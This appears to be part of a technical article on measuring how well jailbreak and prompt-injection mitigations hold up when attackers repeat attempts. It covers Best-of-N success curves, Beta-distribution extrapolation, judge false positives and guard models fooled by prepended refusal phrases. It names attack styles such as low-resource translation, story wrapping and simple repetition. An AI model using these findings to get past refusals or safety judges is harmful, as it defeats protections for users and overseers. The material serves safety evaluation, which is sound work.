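Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this relation to predict ASR@N for large N. Their method, SABER, assumes that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution for values between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α ÷ (α + β). The share of requests still unfulfilled after N attempts is then exactly:

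1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractional numbers. For large N, the formula simplifies to:

1 − ASR@N ≈ c × N^(−α), with c = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)

The parameter α determines how fast the unfulfilled share shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Making ten times as many attempts reduces this share to about a tenth of its previous value if α is 1, but only to 63% if α is 0.2. A small α means that many requests have a close to zero chance of being fulfilled on any one attempt. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

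Differences in difficulty between requests have a large effect even when the average chance of success stays the same. In the running example without the mitigation, 99.4% of requests succeed within 100 attempts if every request has a 5% chance per attempt. If the chances instead follow a Beta distribution with the same average, 84% succeed for α = 1 and only 49% for α = 0.2.

To estimate the parameters, the tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β under which those counts are most likely. This works better than treating each request's observed success rate as its true rate. A request that fails 100 times has an observed rate of zero, which would mean it can never succeed. The Beta model allows for a small chance of success that 100 attempts were too few to reveal.

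Feng and colleagues mostly use an "anchored" version of the estimator, which starts from the measured ASR@n and takes only α from the fit:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

For example, if 40% of requests are still unfulfilled after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%. Starting from a measured value avoids errors in estimating β and corrects for some of the ways real requests deviate from a Beta distribution.

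Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then tried to predict ASR@1000 from only 100 attempts per request. The anchored estimator was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the simple method by 12.04. The paper's introduction gives the anchored estimator's error as 1.25, but the abstract and the average of the 12 individual results both give 1.66. Its largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. They report that the remaining errors tend to be underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

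A single attempt is also a poor basis for ranking attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, an attack in which a trained model writes text to append to the request, succeeded more often on the first attempt than random changes to letters and capitals. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted α was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, so extra attempts helped the random changes more.

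### When a mitigation changes α

The ranking of two mitigations can reverse in the same way. N attempts with a leaky mitigation achieve about as much as rN attempts without it. Replacing N with rN in the simplified formula gives an unfulfilled share of c × r^(−α) × N^(−α), which has a larger constant but the same α. A mitigation that makes hard requests disproportionately harder can instead lower α.

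Suppose that, without a mitigation, the chances in the running example follow a Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 19, which has an average of 5%. One mitigation is leaky and divides every chance by five. The other produces a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 19.8. Both lower the average to 1%.

| Unequal requests | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@N without a mitigation | 5% | 84% | 98% | 99.8% |
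| ASR@N, leaky (α stays at 1) | 1% | 51% | 91% | 99.1% |
| ASR@N, α falls to 0.2 | 1% | 30% | 55% | 71% |
| Cumulative efficacy, leaky | 80% | 40% | 7% | below 1% |
| Cumulative efficacy, α falls to 0.2 | 80% | 64% | 44% | 29% |

The cumulative efficacy of both mitigations eventually approaches zero, but much more slowly for the one that lowers α. To fulfill half of the requests, an attacker needs 19 attempts without a mitigation, just under 100 with the leaky one and about 600 with the one that lowers α. The leaky mitigation multiplies the number of attempts by about five whatever share of requests the attacker aims for, whereas with a lower α the multiplier grows with that share. If some requests can never succeed, ASR@N levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues extend their formula to cover this case.

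A developer should therefore report α with and without the mitigation, using the same attack, judge and requests each time. Otherwise a change in α may come from one of those differences instead of the mitigation. For GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 depending on the attack and the judge.

Feng and colleagues did not compare a model before and after a mitigation. Biroli (2026) came closer in *Escaping Alignment* by attacking both the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and the version trained to follow instructions. Biroli fitted a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, to the chances of success across requests. The fit implies that about two thirds of requests had a chance between 35% and 67% on the base model, and between 0.2% and 7% on the trained one. A leaky mitigation would have lowered the chances without widening their relative spread.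 If the hardest requests on the base model were also the hardest on the trained one, training divided the chance by about nine for an easy request and by more than 150 for a hard one. This result covers only one model, whose training taught much more than refusal, but it suggests that treating safety training as purely leaky can be badly wrong.

### Equal averages, different results

The spread of difficulty can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this with two Llama 2 chat models, 100 harmful requests and 49 decoding settings, which control how a model picks its next word. The most familiar setting is temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises. The researchers drew 49 answers to each request under each setting.

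The average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. Raising the temperature made success less likely for many requests, but it gave others a small chance where they had practically none, and 49 attempts are often enough to succeed at least once when the chance is small.

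As with leaky and all-or-nothing protection, ASR@N is higher when the same number of successes is spread over more requests. A developer who lowered the temperature as a safety measure could therefore find that ASR@49 clearly falls even though the average success rate per attempt does not.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier comparison by other researchers reported 31% for single attempts at the same requests and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, which got about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, and this test set is the one with harmless questions about dating apps, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that fixing one jailbreak may do little to stop someone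 who repeats a plain request.

### The limits of extrapolation

All these predictions assume that the number of very hard requests can be estimated from early attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to success rates on logarithmic axes. Rates for different numbers of attempts come from the same data, so their errors are not independent, and the rates may follow a power law only after far more attempts than the tester can make.

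For example, the share of requests still unfulfilled after N attempts might be the sum of two power laws, 0.9 ÷ N + 0.1 ÷ N^0.1. This share falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten. On log-log axes, a straight line through these two points predicts 0.5% after 1,000 attempts. The true value is 5%, because the second term shrinks much more slowly than the first and eventually makes up most of the sum.

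Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, but they concentrate their attempts on the requests that have succeeded least often, because requests that succeed easily provide almost no information about large N. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with a total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Both methods assume that attempts at a request are independent and have the same chance of success, so they don't account for attackers who learn from earlier refusals.

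The Beta distribution is only an approximation. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, it passed a goodness-of-fit check for nine of the 12 combinations. Biroli tested it over a wider range, with 400 requests and two Qwen models, by fitting it to 100 attempts and predicting the results of up to 10,000. Beyond the fitted range, the Beta distribution's estimate of the unfulfilled share was typically off by a factor of 1.7 for one Qwen model and 1.9 for the other, compared with 1.2 for Biroli's log-normal model.

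The Beta model treats the exponent as constant for large N, but Biroli also found that it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. This could explain why SABER tends to underestimate success rates, since a fit to early attempts would give too low an exponent. Extrapolating from the sum of two power laws described above gives an overestimate instead, so a tester cannot assume that any error will be on the safe side.

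A finite test set stops being informative once N is large enough, even if its requests come from the right distribution. After enough attempts, all requests but the hardest have almost certainly succeeded, so the unfulfilled share depends on that one request and shrinks exponentially, as it does for any single request. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that the share would also eventually shrink exponentially across all possible requests if even the hardest had some minimum chance of success. Biroli argues that the exponential decline seen in experiments may come only from the test set being finite. In random subsets of the 400 requests, the decline began later when the subset was larger.

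In the running example with α = 1 and β = 19, the hardest of 200 requests has about a one in 3,800 chance of succeeding per attempt without the mitigation. Beyond roughly 4,000 attempts, the measured success rate therefore provides almost no information about the harder requests that real users may make, and it overstates how often those would succeed. Extending the range to 40,000 attempts would take about 2,000 requests, and more attempts at the same 200 would not help.

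## What repeated attempts reveal about the mechanism

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish a leaky mitigation from an all-or-nothing one, no matter how many requests it includes. With a million requests in the running example, both mitigations would let about 10,000 succeed, because the result of a single attempt depends only on the average chance of success, not on how that chance varies between requests.

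The difference appears when the tester repeats each request. After 100 attempts at each of 200 requests, about 73 requests have never succeeded with the leaky mitigation, compared with 160 with the all-or-nothing one.

| Successes in 100 attempts | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, leaky mitigation | 73 | 74 | 37 | 12 | 4 |
| Requests, all-or-nothing mitigation | 160 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 30 |

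The number of unbroken requests has a standard deviation of only six or seven, so a tester would hardly ever confuse the two. Ten attempts per request would be too few, because the expected numbers of unbroken requests would be 181 and 184, and chance could easily reverse their order.

### Pairs of successes

These numbers assume that all requests are equally easy to break. A leaky mitigation leaves more requests unbroken when some are harder to break than others, so a high number of unbroken requests does not by itself indicate all-or-nothing protection. The tester also needs results for the same requests without the mitigation.

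One useful comparison relies on pairs of attempts. If a request succeeds with probability p, two independent attempts at it both succeed with probability p². Dividing the average of p² over all requests by the square of the average p gives a measure of how concentrated the successes are:

concentration = average of p² ÷ (average of p)²

The concentration is 1 if all requests are equally easy, and it grows as fewer requests account for more of the successes. A leaky mitigation multiplies every p by r, which multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by r² and leaves the concentration unchanged. An all-or-nothing mitigation that blocks requests regardless of difficulty multiplies the top by r but the bottom by r², so the concentration rises by a factor of 1 ÷ r, or five in the running example. If a mitigation stops a share b of the requests and reduces the others' chance of success by a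 common factor, the concentration rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − b), regardless of the size of that reduction. The tester can therefore estimate b without knowing how difficulty varies between requests.

To estimate the average of p², the tester calculates k(k − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)] for each request, where k is the number of successes in n attempts, and averages the results. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on 25 banking tasks, uses the same calculation to estimate how often two attempts at a task both succeed. Its results show how much concentration can differ between models. In one setting, an Opus model succeeded in all eight attempts on six tasks and failed all eight on another eight tasks, while a Gemini model succeeded in all eight attempts on no task and failed all eight on six tasks. *Bank-World* notes that such estimates apply to new attempts only if attempts at a task are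 independent and the configuration stays fixed.

With 100 attempts at each of 200 requests, the tester can expect about 99 pairs of successes on the same request with the leaky mitigation and 495 with the all-or-nothing one. With two attempts per request, the expected numbers are 0.02 and 0.1. Two attempts per request are enough in principle to tell the mitigations apart, but the test would need tens of thousands of requests.

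A rise in concentration rules out a purely leaky mitigation, but it doesn't prove that any request has become impossible. The mitigation in the previous section that lowers α from 1 to 0.2 triples the concentration, just as completely stopping two thirds of the requests would, but it doesn't completely stop any of them.

### Running the test

The tester should send the same requests to the system with and without the mitigation, using the same attack and judge. Every request should get the same number of attempts, each in a new conversation. Feng and colleagues found that predictions became less accurate when the number of attempts varied between requests. Using fewer requests had a smaller effect. The average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points when they reduced their set from 159 requests to 80, and to 2.9 with 40 requests.

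The tester should also continue after a request succeeds, because stopping at the first success means no request can produce a pair of successes. Continuing also lets the tester compare individual requests. Those that often succeed without the mitigation provide the best evidence of complete protection. Suppose a request succeeds 60 times in 100 without the mitigation. A leaky mitigation with an efficacy of 80% should still allow about 12 successes, and the chance of seeing none is about three in a million. If a request succeeds only five times in 100 without the mitigation, the same leaky mitigation would allow one success on average, and none in 37% of tests.

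The last step is to fit a model to the number of successes per request. The Beta distribution from the previous section gives every request some chance of success, so the tester adds a point mass at zero, which is a share z of requests that never succeed. The probability of k successes is then:

for k = 0: z + (1 − z) × (Beta model's probability of no success)

for k > 0: (1 − z) × (Beta model's probability of k successes)

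Fitting this to both versions of the system gives z₀ without the mitigation and z₁ with it. Some requests may be impossible from the start, perhaps because the model lacks the knowledge to answer them. The share of the remaining requests that the mitigation stops is:

b = (z₁ − z₀) ÷ (1 − z₀)

The tester can then compare the average chance of success among the requests outside the point mass. For the mixed mitigation that stops half of the requests and lowers the chance of success for the others from 5% to 2%, a fit with enough data would give b = 50% and a 60% reduction for the rest. This is more informative than the overall efficacy of 80%.

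Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, needed such a point mass because many of their requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. Even with it, their fit underestimated the measured success rates, so anyone who uses this method should first check that the fitted curve matches the data.

The point mass is best understood as the share of requests whose chance of success is too small for the test to detect, though that chance may not be zero. If a request fails 100 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Suppose a mitigation cut the chance of success to one in 100,000 for four in five requests and left it at 5% for the rest. After 100 attempts at each of 200 requests, about 160 would be unbroken, just as with the all-or-nothing mitigation. After 100,000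 attempts at each, only about 59 would be unbroken, and the cumulative efficacy would have fallen from 80% to 29%.

### A falling hazard in a small model

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) tested three small open models: Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Each model received 60 requests from HarmBench, 20 in each of three categories. Topol sent each request up to ten times, word for word, and stopped once a judge model counted an answer as a success.

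Topol summarised the results as Kaplan-Meier curves, a standard tool in medical research. At each attempt, the method calculates the fraction of remaining requests that did not succeed, then multiplies it by the fractions from earlier attempts. This is useful when patients leave a study early, but here every request stayed in the test until it succeeded or reached ten attempts. The curve therefore shows the share of requests that had not succeeded after N attempts, or 1 − ASR@N.

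After ten attempts, 48% of requests were still unfulfilled for Phi-3 Mini, 90% for Llama and 93% for Qwen. Topol reports that the hazard was largely constant for Llama and Qwen, but they had only six and four successes respectively, too few to show much of a trend. For Phi-3 Mini, the hazard fell from an average of about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts to 3% over the next five.

Topol interprets the high early hazard as a "vulnerability window" in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests monitoring more closely or resetting the conversation during that window. A more likely explanation is depletion, in which the most vulnerable cases fail early and the more resistant ones remain. Each attempt was a single message in a new conversation, so the model had no memory of earlier attempts, and they could not have made it safer after the fifth. Resetting the conversation would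 not help when every attempt already starts in a new one.

The results by category support this explanation. The table shows how many requests would have remained after ten attempts if every request within a category had the same constant chance of success, estimated from the first five attempts.

| Phi-3 Mini, requests still unfulfilled | After 5, measured | After 10, predicted | After 10, measured |
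|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 5 of 20 | 1.3 | 4 |
| General harm | 13 of 20 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Illegal activities | 16 of 20 | 12.8 | 15 |
| All | 34 of 60 | 22.5 | 29 |

If all 60 requests had had the same chance of success, about 19 would have remained unsuccessful after ten attempts. Allowing for differences between categories raises the prediction to between 22 and 23, which explains about a third of the gap to the measured 29. Differences within categories can explain the rest. If each request's chance stays fixed and the chances follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.25 and β = 0.9, then 57% of requests remain unsuccessful after five attempts and 48% after ten, as Topol measured.

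Two parameters can easily fit two numbers, so this match is weak evidence. But the same distribution predicts that the median success comes on the second attempt, which agrees with Topol's result. The data can be explained without assuming that the model's safeguards changed.

On Topol's reading, an attacker who has failed six times faces a safer model than before. But if the cause is depletion, the attacker has merely picked a hard request, and the next request will have the full initial chance of success. Topol also proposes that a system could count attempts and refuse more readily as they accumulate. This could help even if the cause is depletion, because it would lower the chance of success on later attempts.

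### When the chance itself may change

Each attempt on Phi-3 Mini started a fresh conversation, so depletion is the natural explanation there. In other tests, a request's chance of success may change between attempts, for example because the attacker continues in the same conversation or the developer flags the account after several refusals. In those cases, we can't tell from the curve of first successes whether each request became harder or the easy ones dropped out.

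Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a similar result about AI agents failing at ordinary tasks. Researchers often plot the probability that an agent completes a task against the time a person needs for it. Toby Ord and others had inferred from such curves that an agent's hazard of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curves do not support this conclusion, because tasks also differ in difficulty.

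In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability:

p = e^(−Z × (t ÷ s)^k)

Here Z is the difficulty of the task, s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard falls during the task (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1). A common choice for the observed curve is 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β], where h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Zhao proves that any k of at least β can produce this curve, given a suitable distribution of difficulty. If β is 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and we could not tell which even if we measured the curve perfectly.

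Repeated runs provide the missing information. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the exponent in the success curve, so two successes are as likely as one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This factor is 2 for a constant hazard (k = 1), about 1.4 for k = 2 and 4 for k = 0.5.

For example, if β = 0.8 and tasks have the length at which a single run succeeds half the time, two runs both succeed on 33% of the tasks when k = 0.8, 36% when k = 1 and 43% when k = 2. When runs of the same task agree more often, more of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks.

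Zhao applied the method to public data from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. No model's 95% confidence interval was entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's first data release, all the intervals from runs in different batches were within the range that indicates a rising hazard. Results from the second release were less consistent. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten most capable models had an interval entirely within the rising-hazard range. Zhao warns that a value of k above 1 may only mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

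Zhao studied neither jailbreaks nor mitigations, so applying this result to attacks is an extrapolation. The number of attempts corresponds to task length, and the first harmful answer corresponds to the agent's failure. Repeated runs correspond to restarting the whole series of attempts several times for each request. When every attempt starts in a new conversation, a simpler check is to continue after successes and compare the success rate of the first 50 attempts with that of the last 50. No request drops out, so depletion cannot cause a difference, and any clear fall means that the chance of success on individual requests has changed.

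Zhao's method assumes that runs of the same task are independent and equally likely to succeed. It also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a long task begins like a short one. Independence is the assumption that matters most for attacks. If attempts at the same request share a cached answer or a temporary fault, their outcomes will match more often than their chances of success would imply, and a leaky mitigation will look more like an all-or-nothing one.

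As a safeguard, Zhao compares runs from batches started at different times. People testing a mitigation can also spread their attempts over several days and check whether results from the same day agree more often than results from different days. Finding no such pattern would be only mildly reassuring, because in Zhao's simulations, a test for this kind of correlation detected it in only 5% to 13% of cases when its true value was 0.1.

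Zhao also found that the estimates were biased when they excluded tasks that all or none of the other models solved. A tester should therefore keep requests that never succeed.

### Bounds when the mechanism is unknown

Often a reader has only the average success rates with and without a mitigation. As with vaccines, the leaky and all-or-nothing values then limit the cumulative efficacy, under conditions that the proof makes clear. Let q be a request's chance of success with the mitigation, which may vary between requests in any way as long as the average is 1%. *More Bang for the Buck* gives the general formula for the share that succeeds at least once:

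ASR@N = 1 − average of (1 − q)^N

As q increases, 1 − (1 − q)^N rises steeply at first and then flattens, so it is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. ASR@N is therefore at most 1 − (1 − 0.01)^N, which is the value for the leaky mitigation and equals 63.4% after 100 attempts.

The other limit requires the mitigation never to raise a request's chance of success. In the running example, q then lies between zero and p = 5%. A concave curve never falls below the straight line between two of its points, so for every request:

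1 − (1 − q)^N ≥ (q ÷ p) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

When we average over requests, q ÷ p becomes r, and the right-hand side becomes the share of requests that succeed under the all-or-nothing mitigation, which is 19.9% after 100 attempts. Without the mitigation, 99.4% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, so the cumulative efficacy must be between 36% and 80%. After 1,000 attempts, the range is from almost zero to 80%.

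The lower limit of 36% holds even if the mitigation makes some requests easier, but the upper limit might not. In an extreme case, a faulty mitigation could make 1% of requests succeed every time and block all the others. The average success rate would still be 1%, but the cumulative efficacy after 100 attempts would be 99%.

When requests differ in difficulty, cumulative efficacy can fall below the lower limit or above the upper one. Take the earlier example of 100 easy requests with a 9% chance of success and 100 hard ones with a 1% chance. After 100 attempts, a leaky mitigation has a cumulative efficacy of 38%, and an all-or-nothing mitigation that blocks requests regardless of difficulty has one of 80%. A filter that detects only the easy requests might lower their chance of success to 1% and leave that of the hard ones unchanged. The average success rate would again fall from 5% to 1%,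 but the cumulative efficacy would be only 22%. A mitigation that stops all the hard requests and 78 of the easy ones gives the same average success rate but a cumulative efficacy of 86%.

When requests differ in difficulty, the leaky and all-or-nothing values are guaranteed to be limits only if the mitigation lowers the average chance by the same percentage at every level. If a reader cannot check this, the range may need to be wider.

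### Reporting the whole curve

A tester who has made repeated attempts does not need bounds within the tested range and can report ASR@N for every N, with and without the mitigation. This requires no extra attempts. If a request succeeded k times in n attempts, the chance that N of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is:

1 − C(n − k, N) ÷ C(n, N)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Averaging over all requests gives ASR@N for any N up to n, so 100 attempts per request give the whole curve from N = 1 to N = 100.

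Comparing the two curves can reveal the mechanism even without a fitted model. In the running example, a leaky mitigation means that reaching any given success rate takes about five times as many attempts, so the whole curve shifts to the right when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic axis. An all-or-nothing mitigation that blocks easy and hard requests equally often lowers every point on the curve to a fifth of its height. Both patterns hold however much the requests differ in difficulty.

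A single curve of the share of requests still unfulfilled after N attempts shows how much requests differ in their chance of being fulfilled on each attempt. If those chances are spread evenly between zero and one, for example, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the unfulfilled share is 1 ÷ (N + 1).

For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, developers already publish some success rates for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success against every target, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rate is close to the calculated rate at ten attempts but far below it at 100, so the large differences between targets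 only become clear at 100 attempts.

Reporting results for only one number of attempts can leave the mechanism unclear, even when the test is large. In its tests of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported only the average success rate per attempt. For Opus 4.5, that rate fell from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4% with improved safeguards, an efficacy of 82.5%. If all environments were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, the cumulative efficacy after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 24% to 82.5%. This range is only a rough guide because the attacker adapted to earlier results. Anthropic could narrow it by publishing the number of successes in each environment.

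The system card for Opus 4.8 also gives the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, safeguards reduced the rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5% when the model used extended thinking. With ten attempts in each of 129 environments, 0.5% is about six successes. These could all have occurred in one environment or in six different ones, and the share of environments with at least one success shows which is closer to the truth.

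Efficacy after many attempts can also be modest. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through a graphical interface, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards' cumulative efficacy was therefore only 27%.

Measuring success rates at two attempt counts may not distinguish an all-or-nothing mitigation from a leaky one if both rates are low. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates for Opus 4.8 of 0.5% after one attempt and 5.5% after 15, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% for Opus 5. The newer model's rate is 60% lower after one attempt and 64% lower after 15. An all-or-nothing mitigation would keep the cumulative reduction constant, and a leaky one would keep it almost constant at such low success rates. Because the quoted rates are rounded,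 the 60% reduction could also be anywhere between 44% and 73%. To tell the mechanisms apart, the tester would have to continue until a large share of the attacks on the older model had succeeded.

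## How mistakes in judging success distort efficacy

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right. In practice, a judge sometimes counts a harmless answer as a success (a false positive) or overlooks a harmful one (a false negative). Let t be the true positive rate, the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and let f be the false positive rate, the share of failures that it counts as successes. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the tester should expect to measure:

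measured ASR = t × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

In their example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge counts t = 90% of successes and f = 30% of failures as successes for the first system, and t = 76% and f = 16% for the second. If these were the same system before and after a mitigation, the tester would report an efficacy of 23% for a change that had no effect. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% in both cases.

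### Equal errors with and without the mitigation

If t and f don't depend on the mitigation, false negatives alone don't change the measured efficacy. A judge that misses a fifth of all successes lowers the success rates in the running example from 5% and 1% to 4% and 0.8%, but the efficacy is still 80%.

False positives don't cancel in this way, because they add nearly the same amount to both rates. The measured ASR is f + (t − f)p without the mitigation and f + (t − f)rp with it. One minus the ratio of the two simplifies to:

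measured efficacy = true efficacy × (1 − f ÷ measured ASR without the mitigation)

Suppose a mitigation reduces the true success rate per attempt from 5% to 1%, an efficacy of 80%. If the judge has a false positive rate of 1% and no false negatives, the measured rates are 5.95% and 1.99%, and the measured efficacy is only 67%. The loss is much larger when real successes are rare. If the true success rate without the mitigation were 0.1%, the same judge would make an 80% reduction look like 7%, because about nine in ten successes measured without the mitigation would be false positives.

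Vaccine researchers know this bias well. *Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes* explains that a test with many false positives raises the measured disease rates in both the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, which pulls their ratio towards one. In the simulations of *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, false negative rates that were equal in both groups caused almost no bias when there were no false positives, but a false positive rate of 1% always made the vaccine look less effective. In the worst case, the typical estimate of the odds ratio was 38% too high, which would make an efficacy of 90% look like about 86%.

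### When the mitigation changes the style of answers

A mitigation often changes how answers look, which may change the judge's error rates. The measured efficacy can then be too high or too low. The table shows some possibilities for the running example, in which the true efficacy is always 80%.

| Judge's errors | ASR without | ASR with | Measured efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% | 80% |
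| 1% false positives in both groups | 5.95% | 1.99% | 67% |
| 1% false positives without the mitigation, 3% with it | 5.95% | 3.97% | 33% |
| 1% false positives without the mitigation, none with it | 5.95% | 1% | 83% |
| Half of the successes overlooked, but only with the mitigation | 5% | 0.5% | 90% |

False positives might increase if the mitigation replaces short refusals with long, cautious answers on the same topic. Chouldechova and colleagues mention such a case, in which other researchers had noticed that two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful answers. This rarely happened with other models.

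The form of an answer can change the measured success rate more than any plausible mitigation would. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with three judges. One judge only checks whether an answer lacks certain refusal phrases, another is a trained classifier, and the third is a Qwen3 model that follows written scoring rules. For an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the success rate was 96.0% with the phrase check, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the Qwen3 judge. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers chosen for scoring were just translations of the request back into English. The Qwen3 judge is not always the strictest. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, it gave a success rate of 37.3%, while the classifier gave zero.

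The opposite error, overlooking harmful text, can make a mitigation look better than it is. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied nine guard models, which classify prompts and answers as harmful or harmless and can serve as filters or judges. They added a refusal phrase to answers that people had labelled harmful and changed nothing else. WildGuard-7B classified 67% of 282 harmful answers as harmful. Adding "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" at the start reversed that classification for 38% of the 282, leaving about 30% still classified as harmful. Three control phrases, including a sentence about the capital of France, together reversed fewer than 1%.

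The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless, so a model can learn to treat the words of a refusal as proof of safety. Two guards trained on more varied examples of safe answers were barely more sensitive to refusal phrases than to the control phrases. Feng, Zang and colleagues also found that switching off a small share of a guard's internal components largely removed the weakness. Across seven guards, the average share of reversed verdicts fell from 16% to 3%.

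These experiments did not test mitigations, but a similar error could distort a measurement of efficacy. If refusal training only taught a model to apologise before giving the same harmful answers, its true efficacy would be zero. But if WildGuard-7B were the judge and made no false positives, it would flag 30% of those answers instead of 67%, and the tester would measure an efficacy of 56%. Real refusal training does more than teach apologies, but models that apologise and then comply would still inflate its measured efficacy.

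### How repetition multiplies false positives

A judge can err on any attempt, so more failed attempts make at least one false positive more likely. If false positives occur independently at rate f, the chance of at least one in N failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. At a false positive rate of 1%, this chance is 39.5% after 50 failed attempts and 63.4% after 100.

These are the same rates as for the leaky mitigation in the running example, where 1% of attempts really succeed. A mitigation that blocks every attempt would give the same ASR@N curve, the same number of requests with no success and the same number of pairs of successes. A fit with a point mass at zero would not distinguish the two, since every request now has some chance of counting as a success. More attempts or requests would only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

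The next table shows the cumulative efficacy a tester would measure if the false positive rate were 1% both with and without the mitigation and there were no false negatives.

| Cumulative efficacy | | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect block | True | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Measured | 83% | 79% | 36% |
| All-or-nothing | True | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| | Measured | 67% | 63% | 29% |
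| Leaky | True | 80% | 76% | 36% |
| | Measured | 67% | 60% | 13% |

The all-or-nothing mitigation now seems to wear off as attempts accumulate, which would normally be a sign of leaky protection. Efficacy calculated from the average rate per attempt is also biased, but the bias doesn't grow with N. The estimate is 67% for both the leaky and the all-or-nothing mitigation.

False positives may instead fall on the same few requests, for example because the judge misclassifies answers on a particular topic. If it wrongly counted every answer to one request in 100 as a success, a mitigation that blocked everything would look like an all-or-nothing mitigation that leaves 1% of requests unprotected. The shape of the curve therefore depends on both the mitigation and how the judge's errors are distributed.

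Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak, 100 times each, at a common default temperature. In single attempts at the same requests, all three judges counted no successes. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% with the refusal-phrase check, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the Qwen3 judge. Some answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request but no refusal phrase. One of the researchers read the answers and found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests.

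The manual figure is informal because the reader had no written criteria, and nobody has separately validated the Qwen3 judge for this task. But if 42% is correct and the judge missed none of those requests, a false positive rate of about 0.15% per attempt would explain the gap between 42% and 50%. Few validation studies are large enough to detect an error rate that low. The manual reading suggests that much of the increase from zero is real. Similarly, false positives may account for some, but probably not all, of the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues measured when they repeated plain requests.

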